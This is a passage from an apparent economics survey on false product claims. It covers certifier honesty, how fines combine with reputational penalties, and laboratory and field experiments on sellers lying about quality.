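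The buyers in this version overlook the fact that every honest firm would certify when green production costs $20, because it would earn $18.9 with a certificate and only $15.3 without one. Buyers who worked this out would conclude that all uncertified claims were false, and fraud would no longer be profitable. Fraud could succeed only if certificates cost more than about $12, because honest firms would then go without them too. Stricter reasoning by buyers therefore leaves less room for fraud and strengthens the argument for keeping certificates cheap.

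Hamilton and Zilberman reached the opposite conclusion in 2006, that more expensive certification can reduce or even eliminate fraud. Arguedas and Blanco attribute the difference to where the fraud occurs. In Hamilton and Zilberman's model, firms cannot sell a green product without a certificate, and dishonest firms obtain certificates for conventional goods. A higher fee makes this less profitable. In Arguedas and Blanco's model, no false product can pass certification, so a higher fee only discourages honest firms from seeking it. A regulator would need to know which kind of fraud is more common before deciding whether to subsidize certificates.

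The two models also differ on competition. Hamilton and Zilberman find less fraud when barriers to entry limit the number of firms. A possible reason is that a firm with a large market share bears more of the loss when buyers come to distrust green products in general, as in Carriquiry and Babcock's model of shared reputations. Arguedas and Blanco find that fraud becomes less likely as the number of firms grows. With many competitors, honest strategies all earn about the same, so a fraudulent firm that charged the honest price would earn more than anyone else. Other firms would copy it, and buyers would stop believing uncertified claims.

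### What keeps the certifier honest

Buyers who cannot tell whether carrots are organic also cannot easily tell whether the certifier inspected the farm. *Certification of Socially Responsible Behavior*, a study of eco-labels and fair-trade coffee, examines labels that are imperfect for this reason. Introducing such a label is likely to increase the share of green goods, but it can leave society better or worse off.

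How much buyers can trust an imperfect label depends on who applies for it. Suppose that 95% of organic farms pass an inspection and 10% of conventional farms do. If half of the applicants are organic, 90% of the certified farms are actually organic. If only a tenth of the applicants are organic, the figure falls to 51%, even though the inspections are just as accurate.

These are honest mistakes, but a certifier may also lie. Mahenc (2015), in *Honest versus Misleading Certification*, models a certifier that knows whether a product is green and sets the fee that producers pay. Buyers see the label and the price, but not the fee. They know that green goods cost more to produce, so they expect these goods to be priced higher.

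Suppose that buyers would pay $30 for organic food, and between $20 and $30 for conventional food depending on how much they dislike pollution. Across farms, the cost to produce a unit ranges evenly from $0 to $10 for conventional food and from $0 to $12.50 for organic food. If the food is conventional and the certifier says so, its most profitable fee is $15. The price is then $22.50, three-quarters of the buyers purchase the food, and the certifier earns $11.25 per potential buyer. If the certifier instead labels the food organic and charges $20, the price rises to $30, which is what real organic food would sell for. Everyone buys, and the certifier earns $20 per potential buyer.

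Mahenc finds that certification can be honest only if the certifier gives more weight to social welfare than to its own revenue. To make conventional food sell at the organic price, the certifier has to raise its fee. A certifier that cares mainly about revenue welcomes the higher fee, but one that cares mainly about welfare does not, because in the model the fee leaves everyone else worse off. A certifier with other good intentions may still mislabel products. Mahenc cites a model by Feddersen and Gilligan in which an environmental activist labels a green product as harmful because it wants people to consume less.

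A certifier in Mahenc's model risks no future business by lying, since nobody ever exposes the lie. The usual argument for trusting certifiers is that they have more future business to lose than the firms they inspect. Enriques, Romano and Tuch (2024), in *Green Gatekeepers*, describe how this argument applies to auditors and to the banks that help companies sell shares. A company may sell shares only once in many years and be willing to sacrifice its reputation for a single large gain. The bank vouches for one company after another, so investors have more reason to trust it.

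The deterrence condition shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a certifier inspects 200 farms a year and charges each $700, of which $300 pays for the inspection and $400 is profit. By approving one farm that should have failed, it gains at most $700. If it would lose all its clients when exposed, it risks $80,000 of profit in every later year. With δ at 0.9, a 0.1% chance of detection is enough to keep it honest. Skipping every inspection would save it $60,000 a year, but an 8.3% chance of detection would deter that too.

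Farms pay for a certificate only because shoppers pay more for certified food. If shoppers stop trusting the label, farms have no reason to buy it, so the certifier has a reason to keep shoppers' trust even though the farms pay it. This depends on shoppers, or somebody they listen to, finding out about false certificates and caring about them.

Enriques and colleagues doubt that this happens often with green certificates, for three reasons. A green label lets people feel good about a purchase whether or not the label is accurate, so they have little incentive to investigate, like the satisfied customers in McCluskey's model. Buyers who do care about accuracy usually lose little or nothing themselves when a certificate is false, whereas an investor who relies on a careless audit may lose money. And the science behind a claim such as "carbon neutral" may be too complicated for a buyer to check.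 Journalists, scientists and campaign groups can expose some certifiers, but Enriques and colleagues expect them to be less effective here than in financial markets.

A certifier's chance of exposure may be very low, and it may keep much of its profit even after exposure. If only a few certifiers serve a market, buyers may have no better one to turn to. And when a regulation requires a certificate, firms need it even if nobody trusts it. For decades, American rules allowed money-market funds to buy only bonds with sufficiently high ratings from recognised agencies, so even an inaccurate rating could be valuable to an investor who wanted to hold the bond.

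Enriques and colleagues collected data on 456 green certifiers in 25 industries and found that many are opaque, and some do not even disclose the standards they apply. This secrecy makes false certificates harder to expose. The data do not measure how many certificates are false, so the claim that green certifiers are less accurate than auditors rests mainly on the argument about incentives.

The American Energy Star label for efficient appliances shows how checks on certifiers can work. At first the programme relied on manufacturers' own statements, but in 2010 government investigators reported obtaining the label for bogus products. Since 2011 the programme has required certificates from independent bodies. Manufacturers pay these bodies, but other organisations accredit and audit them. The certifiers also arrange tests of a sample of certified products already on sale. Consumers have some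 reason to care whether a certificate is accurate, because a false one means higher electricity bills.

Someone who buys beef with a false animal-welfare label pays no such bill. A Greener World, a non-profit that certifies farms, publishes its welfare standards, but Enriques and colleagues found no way to see its audit results. They propose deciding which green certifiers to regulate, and how, based on how much a false certificate harms the people who rely on it and whether officials and courts can verify its claims.

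## Models that combine fines with lost reputation

A regulator who knows how much future profit a liar would lose can work out how large a fine is still needed to deter lying. This calculation is simple if fines and lost customers don't affect each other. In several of the models below they do, so changing the fine also changes the market penalty.

### The fine that covers the shortfall

Suppose that a firm whose lie comes to light must immediately pay a fine, F, as well as losing its customers. With chance d, a lie then costs the firm both the fine and its future profit, so honesty is at least as profitable as lying if

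G ≤ d[F + δ(h−b)/(1−δ)].

The smallest fine that deters lying is therefore

F = G/d − δ(h−b)/(1−δ).

If this is zero or negative, the market penalty is enough by itself. In the table, the shirt firm gains $10 from a lie, δ is 0.9, and h−b is $10, so exposure costs the firm $90 in future profit.

| Chance of detection | Smallest fine without a market penalty | Smallest fine with a $90 market penalty |
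|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 | $110 |
| 8% | $125 | $35 |
| 10% | $100 | $10 |
| 50% | $20 | none |

The two penalties are substitutes here, because each dollar of lost future profit replaces a dollar of the fine. Once the chance of detection reaches about 11%, the firm stays honest without any fine.

The formula assumes that courts fine every liar whom buyers detect. If buyers detect 5% of lies but courts can prove only 1%, the expected market penalty is still $4.50 and the expected fine must still be $5.50, so the fine itself must be $550 instead of $110.

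### Investigations that inform buyers

Legal investigations can also raise d, the chance of detection. Suppose inspectors publish what they find, and this raises d from 5% to 15%. The expected market penalty then rises from $4.50 to $13.50. This is more than the $10 gain from lying, so the firm becomes honest even if the inspectors never fine anyone.

In this case the two penalties are complements, because each makes the other more effective. With a $20 fine and no market penalty, raising the chance of detection by one percentage point adds 20 cents to the expected cost of a lie. If exposure also costs the firm $90 in future profit, the same increase adds $1.10.

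*Reputation Through Litigation* (Shapira, 2016) describes how lawsuits provide this information. When bad news about a company breaks, customers often cannot tell whether it made an isolated mistake or misbehaves routinely. The company tries to confuse them, and news outlets exaggerate some complaints and play down others. A lawsuit may later force the company to hand over internal emails that show what its managers knew and when. Customers can use this "second opinion" to correct their first reaction.

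Evidence from lawsuits helps deterrence when it corrects buyers' mistakes, either by exposing liars they missed or by clearing honest firms they abandoned. In the earlier example of mistaken detection, buyers caught half of all liars but also wrongly abandoned 5% of honest firms each period. If evidence from lawsuits cleared all the honest firms, the smallest h−b that deters a $10 lie would fall from $3.58 to $2.22.

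Shapira uses this argument against a proposal by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell to abolish product liability for widely sold products. They reason that market forces already provide most of the deterrence, so lawsuits add too little to justify their cost. But if buyers learn about bad products partly through lawsuits, abolishing them also weakens the market penalty. In the shirt example, dismissing the inspectors would return the chance of detection to 5%, and the firm would start lying again.

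Lawsuits inform buyers only if the results become public. A firm that would lose $90 from exposure and $20 in damages will pay a cheated customer up to $110 to settle in secret. If they settle for $40, both are better off than after a public trial, but the firm loses $40 instead of $110 and other buyers learn nothing. *Public Relations Litigation* argues that the publicity from a lawsuit can also improve a business's reputation, even when the business loses.

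### What each penalty wastes

Damages move money from the firm to the buyer, so the payment itself wastes nothing, but lawsuits use up time and lawyers' fees. Boycotts prevent sales that would have benefited both sides. *Reputation and Litigation* (Baker and Choi, 2018) compares these two losses in a model where quality depends partly on luck, so even honest firms sometimes sell bad products and face some lawsuits and boycotts.

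In a preliminary version of Baker and Choi's (2013) model, a single firm sells to a new buyer each period and sets a price that captures all the gains from trade. Suppose the firm sells shirts, 10% of which fade if it is careful and 90% if it is careless, and carelessness saves $10 per shirt. Because carelessness raises the chance of fading by 80 percentage points, a faded shirt must cost the firm at least $12.50 ($10 ÷ 0.8) to keep it careful.

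If buyers can see that a shirt has faded, they can impose this loss by refusing to buy for a while. Even a careful firm will trigger such a boycott with one shirt in ten, so the lost sales cost it an average of $1.25 per shirt, which nobody receives.

Now suppose that the firm promises damages instead. Suing would cost half of buyers $5 and the other half $30. If damages are $25, only the first group sues, and the threat of their lawsuits is just enough to keep the firm careful. One shirt in 20 leads to a lawsuit, so suing costs buyers an average of 25 cents per shirt. Buyers pay more for the shirt because they may receive damages, and the higher price compensates the firm for paying them.

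If the saving from carelessness rises to $11, damages have to rise to $27.50. The same buyers sue as before, so the extra deterrence adds no cost. Baker and Choi call this the inframarginal effect. Harsher boycotts don't have this effect, because they deter the firm only by destroying more sales. In the example, their cost would rise from $1.25 to $1.38 per shirt. Choi and Baker (2015) make a similar point about long-term relationships, where the value of future trade largely determines both how well the threat of ending the relationship deters and how much is lost if the threat is carried out.

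Higher damages can also attract new lawsuits. When damages reach $30, the other half of buyers start suing, and legal costs jump from 25 cents to $1.75 per shirt. If carelessness saves the firm $13, the cheapest solution is to keep damages just below $30 and rely on a short boycott after each successful lawsuit for the remaining deterrence. This combination costs about 38 cents per shirt. A firm may therefore choose to combine the two penalties even when either would be enough alone.

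The legal rule affects how much buyers learn from a judgment. Under strict liability, the firm pays whenever a shirt fades, so a judgment against it shows only that the shirt was bad. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if the court also finds that it was careless, so later buyers learn more. But buyers who trust the firm expect to lose such a case unless the court makes a mistake. If courts wrongly blame 20% of careful firms, a trusting buyer who must spend $5 to sue will do so only if damages are at least $25. If courts wrongly blame 5%, damages must be at least $100. If courts never made mistakes, buyers who trusted the firm would never sue, so it could be careless without risk.

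Legal sanctions can also make boycotts less costly. Baker and Choi cite a product-liability model by Ganuza and colleagues that reaches this result, assuming that lawsuits are free but the law limits what firms pay. In the shirt example, suppose every buyer of a faded shirt automatically receives $5. A careless firm then pays an average of $4 more per shirt than a careful one. Boycotts have to supply only the other $6 of deterrence, and their cost falls from $1.25 to 75 cents per shirt.

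Court errors undo part of this saving. If courts misjudge, in one case out of five, whether a shirt has faded, a careless firm pays only $2.40 more than a careful one, and the cost of boycotts rises to 95 cents.

In Baker and Choi's model, a buyer who boycotts the firm buys nothing. Boycotts are less wasteful in a market with many sellers, because buyers can switch to another seller.

### Should reputation lead regulators to cut fines?

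In 2001 Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat argued that courts should account for lost reputation when setting legal penalties. The shortfall formula seems to support this, since it subtracts the market penalty from the fine. Iacobucci objects that cutting the fine changes the market penalty.

Suppose half of all firms are good and half are bad. Honest labelling costs a good firm $90 and a bad one $150. A firm later earns $100 if buyers know it is good, $20 if they know it is bad, and $60 if they cannot tell. Buyers can see which firms lied, even if a court cannot always prove it.

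| Expected fine | Firms that are honest | Future profit lost by lying |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | none | $40 |
| $60 | good firms only | $80 |
| $120 | all | $40 |

Abolishing a fine can also reduce the market penalty. Consider a case where the expected fine is $60, liars also lose $80 in future profit, and honesty costs good firms $90. If a regulator decided that the lost profit made the fine unnecessary and abolished it, good firms would start lying too, because honesty would cost them more than lying. Buyers could then no longer tell good firms from bad ones, and the market penalty would fall to $40. Abolishing the $60 fine would therefore reduce the total penalty by $100, from $140 to $40.

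The market penalty follows the opposite pattern if firms' costs of honesty are spread along a bell curve instead of taking two values. When only the best 5% of firms are honest, their average cost is 2.2 standard deviations below that of the liars. If a higher fine makes half the firms honest, the difference falls to 1.6, so buyers have less reason to prefer an honest firm. At very high fines the difference grows again, because only the worst firms still lie. Regulators would therefore need to know how costs vary across firms to predict even whether a higher fine will raise or lower the market penalty.

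Iacobucci also argues that the fine that deters the most lies may not be the best one. In the two-type example, a fine of $120 makes every firm honest, but buyers can no longer tell which are good. Suppose each firm later sells something the law does not regulate, and buyers will purchase it only from a firm they know is good. These sales take place with the $60 fine but not with the $120 one. Whether they are worth more than the harm from the bad firms' lies depends on the market. If a good reputation merely allows a firm to charge more for the same sales, knowing which firms are good has no value to society as a whole.

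How regulators reach a given expected fine also matters. The economist Gary Becker observed in 1968 that detection uses up resources while a fine only transfers money, which suggests catching few offenders and fining them heavily. A 50% chance of a $20 fine and a 5% chance of a $200 fine both have an expected cost of $10. But suppose that only bad firms lie, and that buyers learn of lies only from the courts. If half of all firms are good, an unpunished firm has a 67% chance of being good in the first case and only a 51% chance in the second. A punished firm is certainly bad in both cases, so punishment damages its reputation less when detection is rare.

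Fluet and Mungan (2022) find in *Reputational versus Beckerian Sanctions* that this dilution makes offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. They conclude that combining extreme fines with rare detection is inefficient if imposing sanctions is costly to society.

### When buyers gain from some false claims

Even a regulator who could stop all false claims at no cost might do better to allow some. In the example based on Rhodes and Wilson's model, half of a monopolist's products are good, and a good product is worth $150 more to every buyer than a poor one. The next table adds buyers' gain to this example, which is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay. Both this gain and the firm's profit are averages per potential buyer.

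| Penalty for a false claim | Poor firms that lie | Price of a product described as good | Buyers' gain | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $125 | none | $150.00 | $31.25 | $87.50 |
| $75 | half | $100.00 | $40.63 | $62.50 |
| $0 | all | $87.50 | $38.28 | $76.56 |

Buyers do best in the middle row, although a third of the claims they see are false. Because some firms lie, buyers doubt the claim, and a good firm can charge only $100 instead of $150. Buyers of good products save $50 each, and these savings add up to more than the losses of buyers who pay $100 for a poor one.

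This works only if buyers are rational, because gullible buyers would keep paying $150. Good products must also be sufficiently better than poor ones. If the difference in the example were less than $100, buyers would do best with no lying. Rhodes and Wilson find that strict penalties are best when the poor product is particularly harmful. Letting firms with poor products lie also reduces the reward for investing in quality, but some lying can still be best for buyers when the model includes this effect.

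Rhodes and Wilson apply the argument to Nurofen, whose manufacturer sold four painkillers in Australia for specific kinds of pain. They cost twice as much as its normal product but were effectively identical to it. The fine was 6 million Australian dollars, while one estimate of the proceeds was 45 million. Rhodes and Wilson suggest that the moderate fine may have been optimal because the pills did no physical harm, though this depends on the exact values in the model.

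Before it knows the quality of its product, the monopolist in the table prefers the strictest penalty, because buyers will pay more if they fully trust its claims. An industry that regulates its own advertising may therefore choose rules that are stricter than is good for buyers, though the usual fear is that it will be too lenient.

Piccolo, Tedeschi and Ursino (2015), in *How Limiting Deceptive Practices Harms Consumers*, reach a stronger conclusion about competing firms. Two firms sell products that cost nothing to make. The buyer knows that one product is worth $100 to them and the other $60, but not which is which. If a false claim carries a fine of at least $40, only the better firm can profitably claim high quality. It charges $40, the difference in value between the two products, and the buyer gains $60.

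With no fine, both firms make the same claim, the buyer cannot tell them apart, and competition drives the price down to zero. The buyer gets a product worth $80 on average for free, so deception leaves them $20 better off than truthful claims would. A fine of $30 is the worst of the three cases for the buyer. It is too low to stop the false claim, but the dishonest firm has to cover it, so both firms charge $30 and the buyer's gain falls to $50.

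The result depends on strong price competition. Without a fine, the firms could also settle on a price of $80, which would leave the buyer with no gain from the purchase. With a single firm of unknown quality, a fine of $20 is best for the buyer because it is high enough to make the claim credible but low enough to limit what a good firm can charge.

Buyers also gain at the firms' expense. Without a fine, the buyer receives the worse product half the time, so the total value of the sale falls from $100 to $80. A later model, in *Deceptive Advertising with Rational Buyers* (Piccolo, Tedeschi and Ursino 2018), covers products that buyers cannot judge even after use. There too, the level of deterrence that is best for consumers is lower than the level that is best for society.

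Neither argument is a reason to prefer punishment by customers to punishment by courts. Prices depend on how much the seller loses by making a false claim, regardless of who imposes the loss, so a severe market penalty would remove the price cuts just as a severe fine does.

### Why a low fine can be worse than none

*Regulating Product Communication* (Janssen and Roy, 2019) studies two firms that can convince buyers of their quality through their prices or through a direct claim, such as an advertisement. Each firm knows only its own quality, and better products cost more to make. Making a claim costs money even if it is true.

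If lying carries no penalty, buyers ignore claims and judge quality by price. A high price is convincing only if a firm with a poor product earns more by charging less. That firm must therefore keep enough customers at its low price, even when its competitor has a better product. Buyers then choose the poor product even though the good one would create more value.

Suppose that each firm has a 50% chance of having a good product, which costs $30 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer. A poor one costs $10 and is worth $60. Making a claim costs $4 per potential buyer. Solving the model for three levels of the fine gives these averages per buyer:

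| Fine for a false claim | Buyers' gain | Both firms' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | $35 | $55 |
| $4 | $44 | $7 | $51 |
| $30 | $55 | $6 | $61 |

With a $4 fine, buyers start to find claims credible, so good firms pay to make them in order to compete. But poor firms still have some incentive to imitate good ones, and buyers end up with the poor product whenever the two firms differ in quality. The claims cost $4 in total and do not improve what buyers receive. With a $30 fine, a good firm can make a convincing claim and undercut its competitor, so buyers always get the good product when one is available.

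The low fine is therefore worse than no fine for society as a whole, but it benefits buyers. Their gain more than doubles because competition cuts the price of a good product from $90 to $58. Firms with either type of product lose, and their losses exceed the buyers' gain. Janssen and Roy suggest that this may explain why whole industries, including firms with good products, oppose penalties for false claims. Rhodes and Wilson's monopolist, which faces no competition, prefers strict penalties.

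A high fine helps society only if honest claims are cheap to make. In this example, if making a claim cost slightly more than $10 per buyer, any fine large enough to make firms advertise would waste more than it saved, and the best fine would be zero. No firm lies in any of these outcomes, because Janssen and Roy assume that buyers draw strict inferences from unexpected prices and that good products cost more to make. False claims can occur if the two products cost the same to make, as in the models of Rhodes and Wilson and of Piccolo and colleagues.

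In Janssen and Roy's model, the cost of lying includes damage to reputation as well as fines. A seller who expects to lose $4 in future profit by lying is therefore in the middle row before any regulator acts. A $4 fine on top of that would achieve little, but a $26 fine would move the market to the last row.

### Relying on customers or on courts

The case for relying on customers is strongest when they often detect lies and the seller has valuable future business to lose. At a 50% chance of detection, no fine is needed to deter the shirt firm from lying, and lawsuits only add costs if buyers learn nothing new from them. Polinsky and Shavell's proposal rests on this reasoning and is most convincing for products that many people buy and discuss.

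Customers can also punish lies that courts cannot prove, such as a false claim that a shirt will stay soft. If a court imposes a fine F on liars with probability d and on honest firms with probability e, lying raises a firm's expected fine by only (d−e)F. If judges can only guess, d equals e, so even a very large fine does not deter lying, and it may lead honest firms to stop describing their shirts as soft.

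Legal sanctions are hardest to replace when the seller has no future profit to lose, as when a firm is about to close. The fine must then be the full G/d, which is $200 for a lie that gains the seller $10 and has a 5% chance of detection, and the seller needs enough money to pay it. If the firm has only $30, no fine can deter the lie unless the chance of detection is at least one in three.

Customers may also have little reason to leave over a lie that harms only other people, such as a false claim that a shirt's dye does not pollute rivers. People living downstream bear the harm, but they may have no purchases to withhold. A fine then has to provide almost all the deterrence, and regulators have to look for the lie themselves, because most buyers gain nothing by finding it.

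## Laboratory and field experiments

The models either assume that buyers who discover a lie will buy less or pay less, or derive from assumptions about what buyers know and want that they will respond this way. Experimenters can observe this reaction by letting people trade for money and changing one condition at a time, such as whether buyers know who sold them a product or whether sellers have to keep their word.

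### Markets where sellers could lie about quality

Lynch, Miller, Plott and Porter ran 21 experimental markets in which buyers did not know the quality of goods before purchase. The participants were students at Boston University, the California Institute of Technology and Pasadena City College. According to their report to the US Federal Trade Commission, *Experimental Studies of Markets with Buyers Ignorant of Quality Before Purchase* (1986), the need to attract repeat purchases did not give sellers enough reason to supply good quality, but a rule requiring truthful advertising did.

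A typical market had eight buyers and six sellers, and each seller could sell two units per period. Sellers chose between two grades, a Super that cost 120 francs (the experiment's currency) to make and a Regular that cost 20. If buyers could have seen the grade, competition would have set the price at about 300 francs for a Super and 165 for a Regular. But buyers learned the grade only after they had agreed to pay.

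When sellers were anonymous and no rule held them to a promise, 384 of the 399 units they sold were low-grade "Regulars". By the fourth period, average prices were within 5 francs of 165 in all but one of these markets. As in Akerlof's used-car market, buyers protected themselves by paying every seller less, and the traders achieved only 72% of the possible gains from trade. When any claim about the grade had to be true, 275 of the 308 units sold were high-grade "Supers", and the traders achieved more than 95% of the gains. Sellers did not need to be forced to make claims, since 64 of the 65 Supers sold carried one when claims were optional but had to be true.

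In three markets, sellers had identifying numbers and could describe their units as they liked. They described 103 of 147 units as Supers, 61 of them falsely. The claim was still slightly informative because sellers made it for all 42 real Supers. A unit described as a Super had a 41% chance of being one, compared with 29% for all units. Average prices rose slightly at first in two of the markets but soon returned to their earlier level.

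According to the deterrence condition, identified sellers should have had enough future profit at stake to deter them from lying. A seller who delivers a Regular for 300 francs saves 100 francs on production. If buyers find out at once and pay that seller only 165 francs from then on, as Klein and Leffler's theory implies, the profit on each later unit falls from 180 francs to 145. The lie therefore becomes unprofitable after three more sales, and a seller could sell two units in every period.

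Contrary to the theory, buyers often kept paying high prices to sellers who had been exposed. Even the buyer who valued a Regular most lost money by paying more than 180 francs for one. On 25 occasions an identified seller delivered a Regular for more than that, everyone was informed, and the seller still made the next sale above 180 francs. In ten cases a buyer who had been cheated paid the same seller more than 180 francs again within the next period. The profit after exposure, b, was therefore often much higher than in the theory.

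Buyers were also slow to reward honesty. A seller who wanted a reputation had to deliver Supers at Regular prices until buyers noticed, and in some markets buyers never paid more. Lynch and colleagues suggest that some buyers may have thought a seller was delivering good units only to cheat them later. Unlike Shapiro's newcomers, these sellers could not count on a premium later.

Reputation worked better when lying was less profitable. In two markets the experimenters cut the cost of a Super to 40 or 45 francs, so a seller saved only 20 or 25 francs by lying but stood to lose at least 110 francs on each later unit if exposed. Sellers delivered many more Supers and received higher prices. In one of these markets, traders captured 83% of the possible gains, up from 73%, even though selling only Regulars would now have captured just 56%.

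Who learned of a lie also mattered. In a Caltech market where everybody heard which grade each seller had delivered, buyers paid 270 francs or more for a Regular only four times. In two other Caltech markets, where only the buyer concerned found out, buyers did so 28 and 15 times. When the experimenters hid the sellers' identities in the last two periods of the first market, the share of gains achieved fell from an average of 93% to 80%.

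The three groups of students behaved very differently. Traders at Caltech achieved 93% of the possible gains when sellers were identified, grades were publicly announced and there were no claims, while traders at Pasadena City College achieved 71% under the same conditions. The difference almost disappeared when a rule requiring truthful claims was enforced. Repeat purchase relies on buyers to remember, draw conclusions and switch sellers, so its success in one group is weak evidence of how well it would work in another.

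The sessions were also short. The longest market had 14 periods. The students did not know which period would be the last, but they knew the session would take about three hours, so some sellers may have behaved like firms about to close. *The Robustness of Lemons in Experimental Markets* (2022) repeats the experiment with a deliberately vague end and again finds that identifying sellers is not enough to produce efficient trade.

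### Liability and reputation for credence goods

Buyers in these markets always found out what they had bought. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter instead studied credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after purchase. They recruited 936 students and assigned them to 16 versions of a market, each lasting 16 periods, with four customers and four sellers in every group.

Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be minor or major, and only the seller can tell which. A minor treatment costs the seller 2 points and solves only a minor problem. A major treatment costs 6 points and solves either. A customer whose problem is solved earns 10 points minus the price. A seller can undertreat a customer with a major problem, but the customer notices because the problem remains. A seller can also overcharge a customer with a minor problem by giving the minor treatment and charging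 for the major one, which the customer cannot detect directly.

The experimenters turned each of four conditions on or off. With liability, the seller had to solve the problem. With verifiability, the seller could charge only for the treatment actually given. With reputation, customers could recognise a seller they had met before, but did not learn how that seller had treated others. With competition, they could choose among all four sellers instead of being assigned one at random. The table shows eight of the 16 versions.

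| Conditions switched on | Customers who traded | Major problems undertreated | Minor problems overcharged | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 7.1 |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 7.1 |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 5.4 |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 5.8 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | impossible | 6.4 |
| Verifiability and reputation | 60% | 38% | impossible | 6.6 |
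| Liability | 82% | impossible | 75% | 7.8 |
| Liability and reputation | 76% | impossible | 70% | 7.6 |

Liability had by far the largest effect. It raised the share of possible gains that the market achieved from 18% to 84%, although customers paid about 10% more. Verifiability alone had almost no effect, although the theory predicted that it would work as well as liability. Dulleck and colleagues note with some irony that Dulleck and Kerschbamer's earlier survey had recommended that customers check repairs by asking the mechanic for the replaced part.

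Without liability or verifiability, reputation made customers more willing to trade but did not reduce undertreatment. Sellers' average profit rose from 2.7 to 3.2 points per period. Customers earned less than one point, compared with the 1.6 they would have received by staying out of the market. Being able to recognise a seller may therefore have made customers too trusting.

The deterrence condition helps explain why sellers had so little to fear. Suppose a seller charges 8 points, a common price for the major treatment, whatever the problem. Treating customers properly costs 4 points on average, which leaves a profit of 4. Without a customer the seller receives 1.6, so each lost visit costs 2.4 points. Since a seller meets any particular customer only once in four periods on average, losing that customer for good costs 0.6 points per period. Undertreatment saves 4 points at once, so it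 is profitable unless at least seven periods remain, even if the customer never returns. In a market with 16 periods, the condition fails from the tenth period on. Under strict reasoning, deterrence would be even weaker, because everyone knew when the market would end.

In the versions with neither reputation nor liability, 32% of customers whom a seller had just undertreated traded in the next period, compared with 57% of those who had just received a sufficient treatment. But customers could not identify the seller, so sellers as a group lost substantial trade, while the one responsible bore only a small part of the loss.

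Reputation reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, although customers could not directly observe whether they had been overcharged. This may be because charging the lower price is a visible sign of honesty. A customer who has paid the higher price on four visits to the same seller has reason to suspect overcharging, because an honest seller would charge only one customer in 16 the higher price four times in a row.

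More than a quarter of the sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 periods even when all four conditions were absent. The repeat-purchase models overstate how large the market penalty must be for such sellers. They may understate it for the other sellers, because real customers often return to a seller who has cheated them.

Reputation has stronger effects when buyers can detect every lie. Huck, Lünser and Tyran ran similar experiments in 2007 and 2008, in which all buyers needed high quality and could tell at once if they had not received it. Sellers with a reputation to protect provided it much more often. Unlike the students at Caltech, buyers who knew only their own experience did as well as buyers who could see every seller's record, so it remains unclear how much public information adds.

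### When honest treatment can fail

*Sellers' Defensive Behavior in Credence Goods Markets with Uncertain Outcomes* (Song, 2022) is about a market where even the right treatment sometimes fails through bad luck. Unlike in the 16-period experiment, an unsolved problem therefore does not prove that the seller cheated. A disappointed buyer can make a costly complaint that forces the seller to pay compensation. To avoid complaints, a seller can provide a more thorough treatment than the buyer needs, as a doctor might hospitalize a patient with influenza.

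The market ran for more than 60 periods, which gave sellers far more future business to protect. In half of the versions, everyone could see each seller's past treatments and how often buyers overall had complained. Without this record, most sellers overtreated and most buyers complained about failures. Buyers complained significantly less when the record was available, but still more than 70% of the time.

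Sellers changed their behaviour significantly only in the later periods, and only when Song added a reminder that both sides would be better off with appropriate treatment and no complaints. A long horizon and a public record were therefore not enough on their own. This fits the model of mistaken detection, in which honesty protects a seller less if buyers also punish bad luck. But the experiment is mainly about unnecessary care, and its results may not carry over to false claims about a product.

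### Do buyers punish lies they expect?

Cason and Gangadharan reported in 2002 that reputation and unverified claims sometimes improved environmental quality in laboratory markets, but that only third-party certification did so reliably.

In *Fool Me if You Want* (2025), Dini examined what buyers do when they have good reason to suspect a lie but cannot prove it. The experiment, held in Bologna in 2024 and 2025, had 308 participants and used real products, including chocolate, coffee and toothpaste. Each seller received a green or a conventional product and could claim that a conventional one was green. A green claim raised the price to a fixed higher level, for example from €1.80 to €3.00 for chocolate. An inspector caught false claims with a known probability, removed them and imposed a fine of €0.60.

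Sellers of conventional products made a false claim 62.6% of the time when the chance of detection was 1%, and 38.2% of the time when it was 50%. The stricter regime deterred many lies, although Dini had predicted that it would deter all of them.

The size of the price premium explains some of the remaining lies. Dini chose the prices so that half of buyers would accept a product at either price. If they do, and the chance of detection is 50%, a false claim brings in a quarter of the premium on average and costs 30 cents in expected fines. Lying is then profitable if the premium is more than €1.20. The premium was exactly €1.20 for chocolate and €1.60 for coffee, and sellers lied about these products 62% and 57% of the time. For the other five products, the premium was 70 cents or less, and sellers lied between 20% and 37% of the time. The fine would have had to be at least 80 cents to deter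 a coffee seller who cared only about money.

Buyers hardly reacted to the difference between the two regimes. They knew the chance of detection, the fine and both prices, and their later estimates of how often sellers lied were close to the truth. Yet they bought 43.4% of the products with a green claim when detection was rare and 44% when it was common. When they had to name the most they would pay before seeing the prices, they did discount doubtful claims, offering an average of €2.36 at a 1% chance of detection and €2.55 at 50%. Participants in a separate auction, who knew all the claims were true, offered €2.63.

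Some buyers seemed to prefer products they distrusted. When detection was rare, participants who attached less importance to the environment bought 51% of the green products if they expected sellers to lie and 25% if they did not. Dini thinks they may have misunderstood the effect of enforcement. Other participants may have wanted the chocolate, or have been content with a doubtful label, like the buyers in McCluskey's model.

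These buyers could not punish a particular liar, because they met a different seller in each round, received no feedback, and could not tell even from the packaging they took home whether a claim was true. They could only refuse green products in general, which would have penalised honest sellers too. The experiment therefore shows that suspicion alone creates little market penalty, but it leaves open what buyers would do once a seller's claim was exposed as false.

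Laboratory buyers are better prepared than shoppers because the instructions tell them how sellers can cheat. In the credence-goods experiment, they also had to answer test questions about the rules before they could take part. People who are not expecting a lie may believe false claims more readily. But the sums at stake in the laboratory are small. The participants in Bologna earned €11.70 on average, including €5 for turning up, and the 936 students earned about €14. Buyers who forgive a seller over such small sums might not do so over the price of a car.

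### Field experiments

In real markets, a seller with a good reputation may also take better photographs or answer questions faster, so a higher price does not prove that buyers are paying for the reputation. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by working with an experienced dealer in vintage postcards. He prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new one. The bidders were ordinary eBay users, and postage, billing and payment were the same for all the names.

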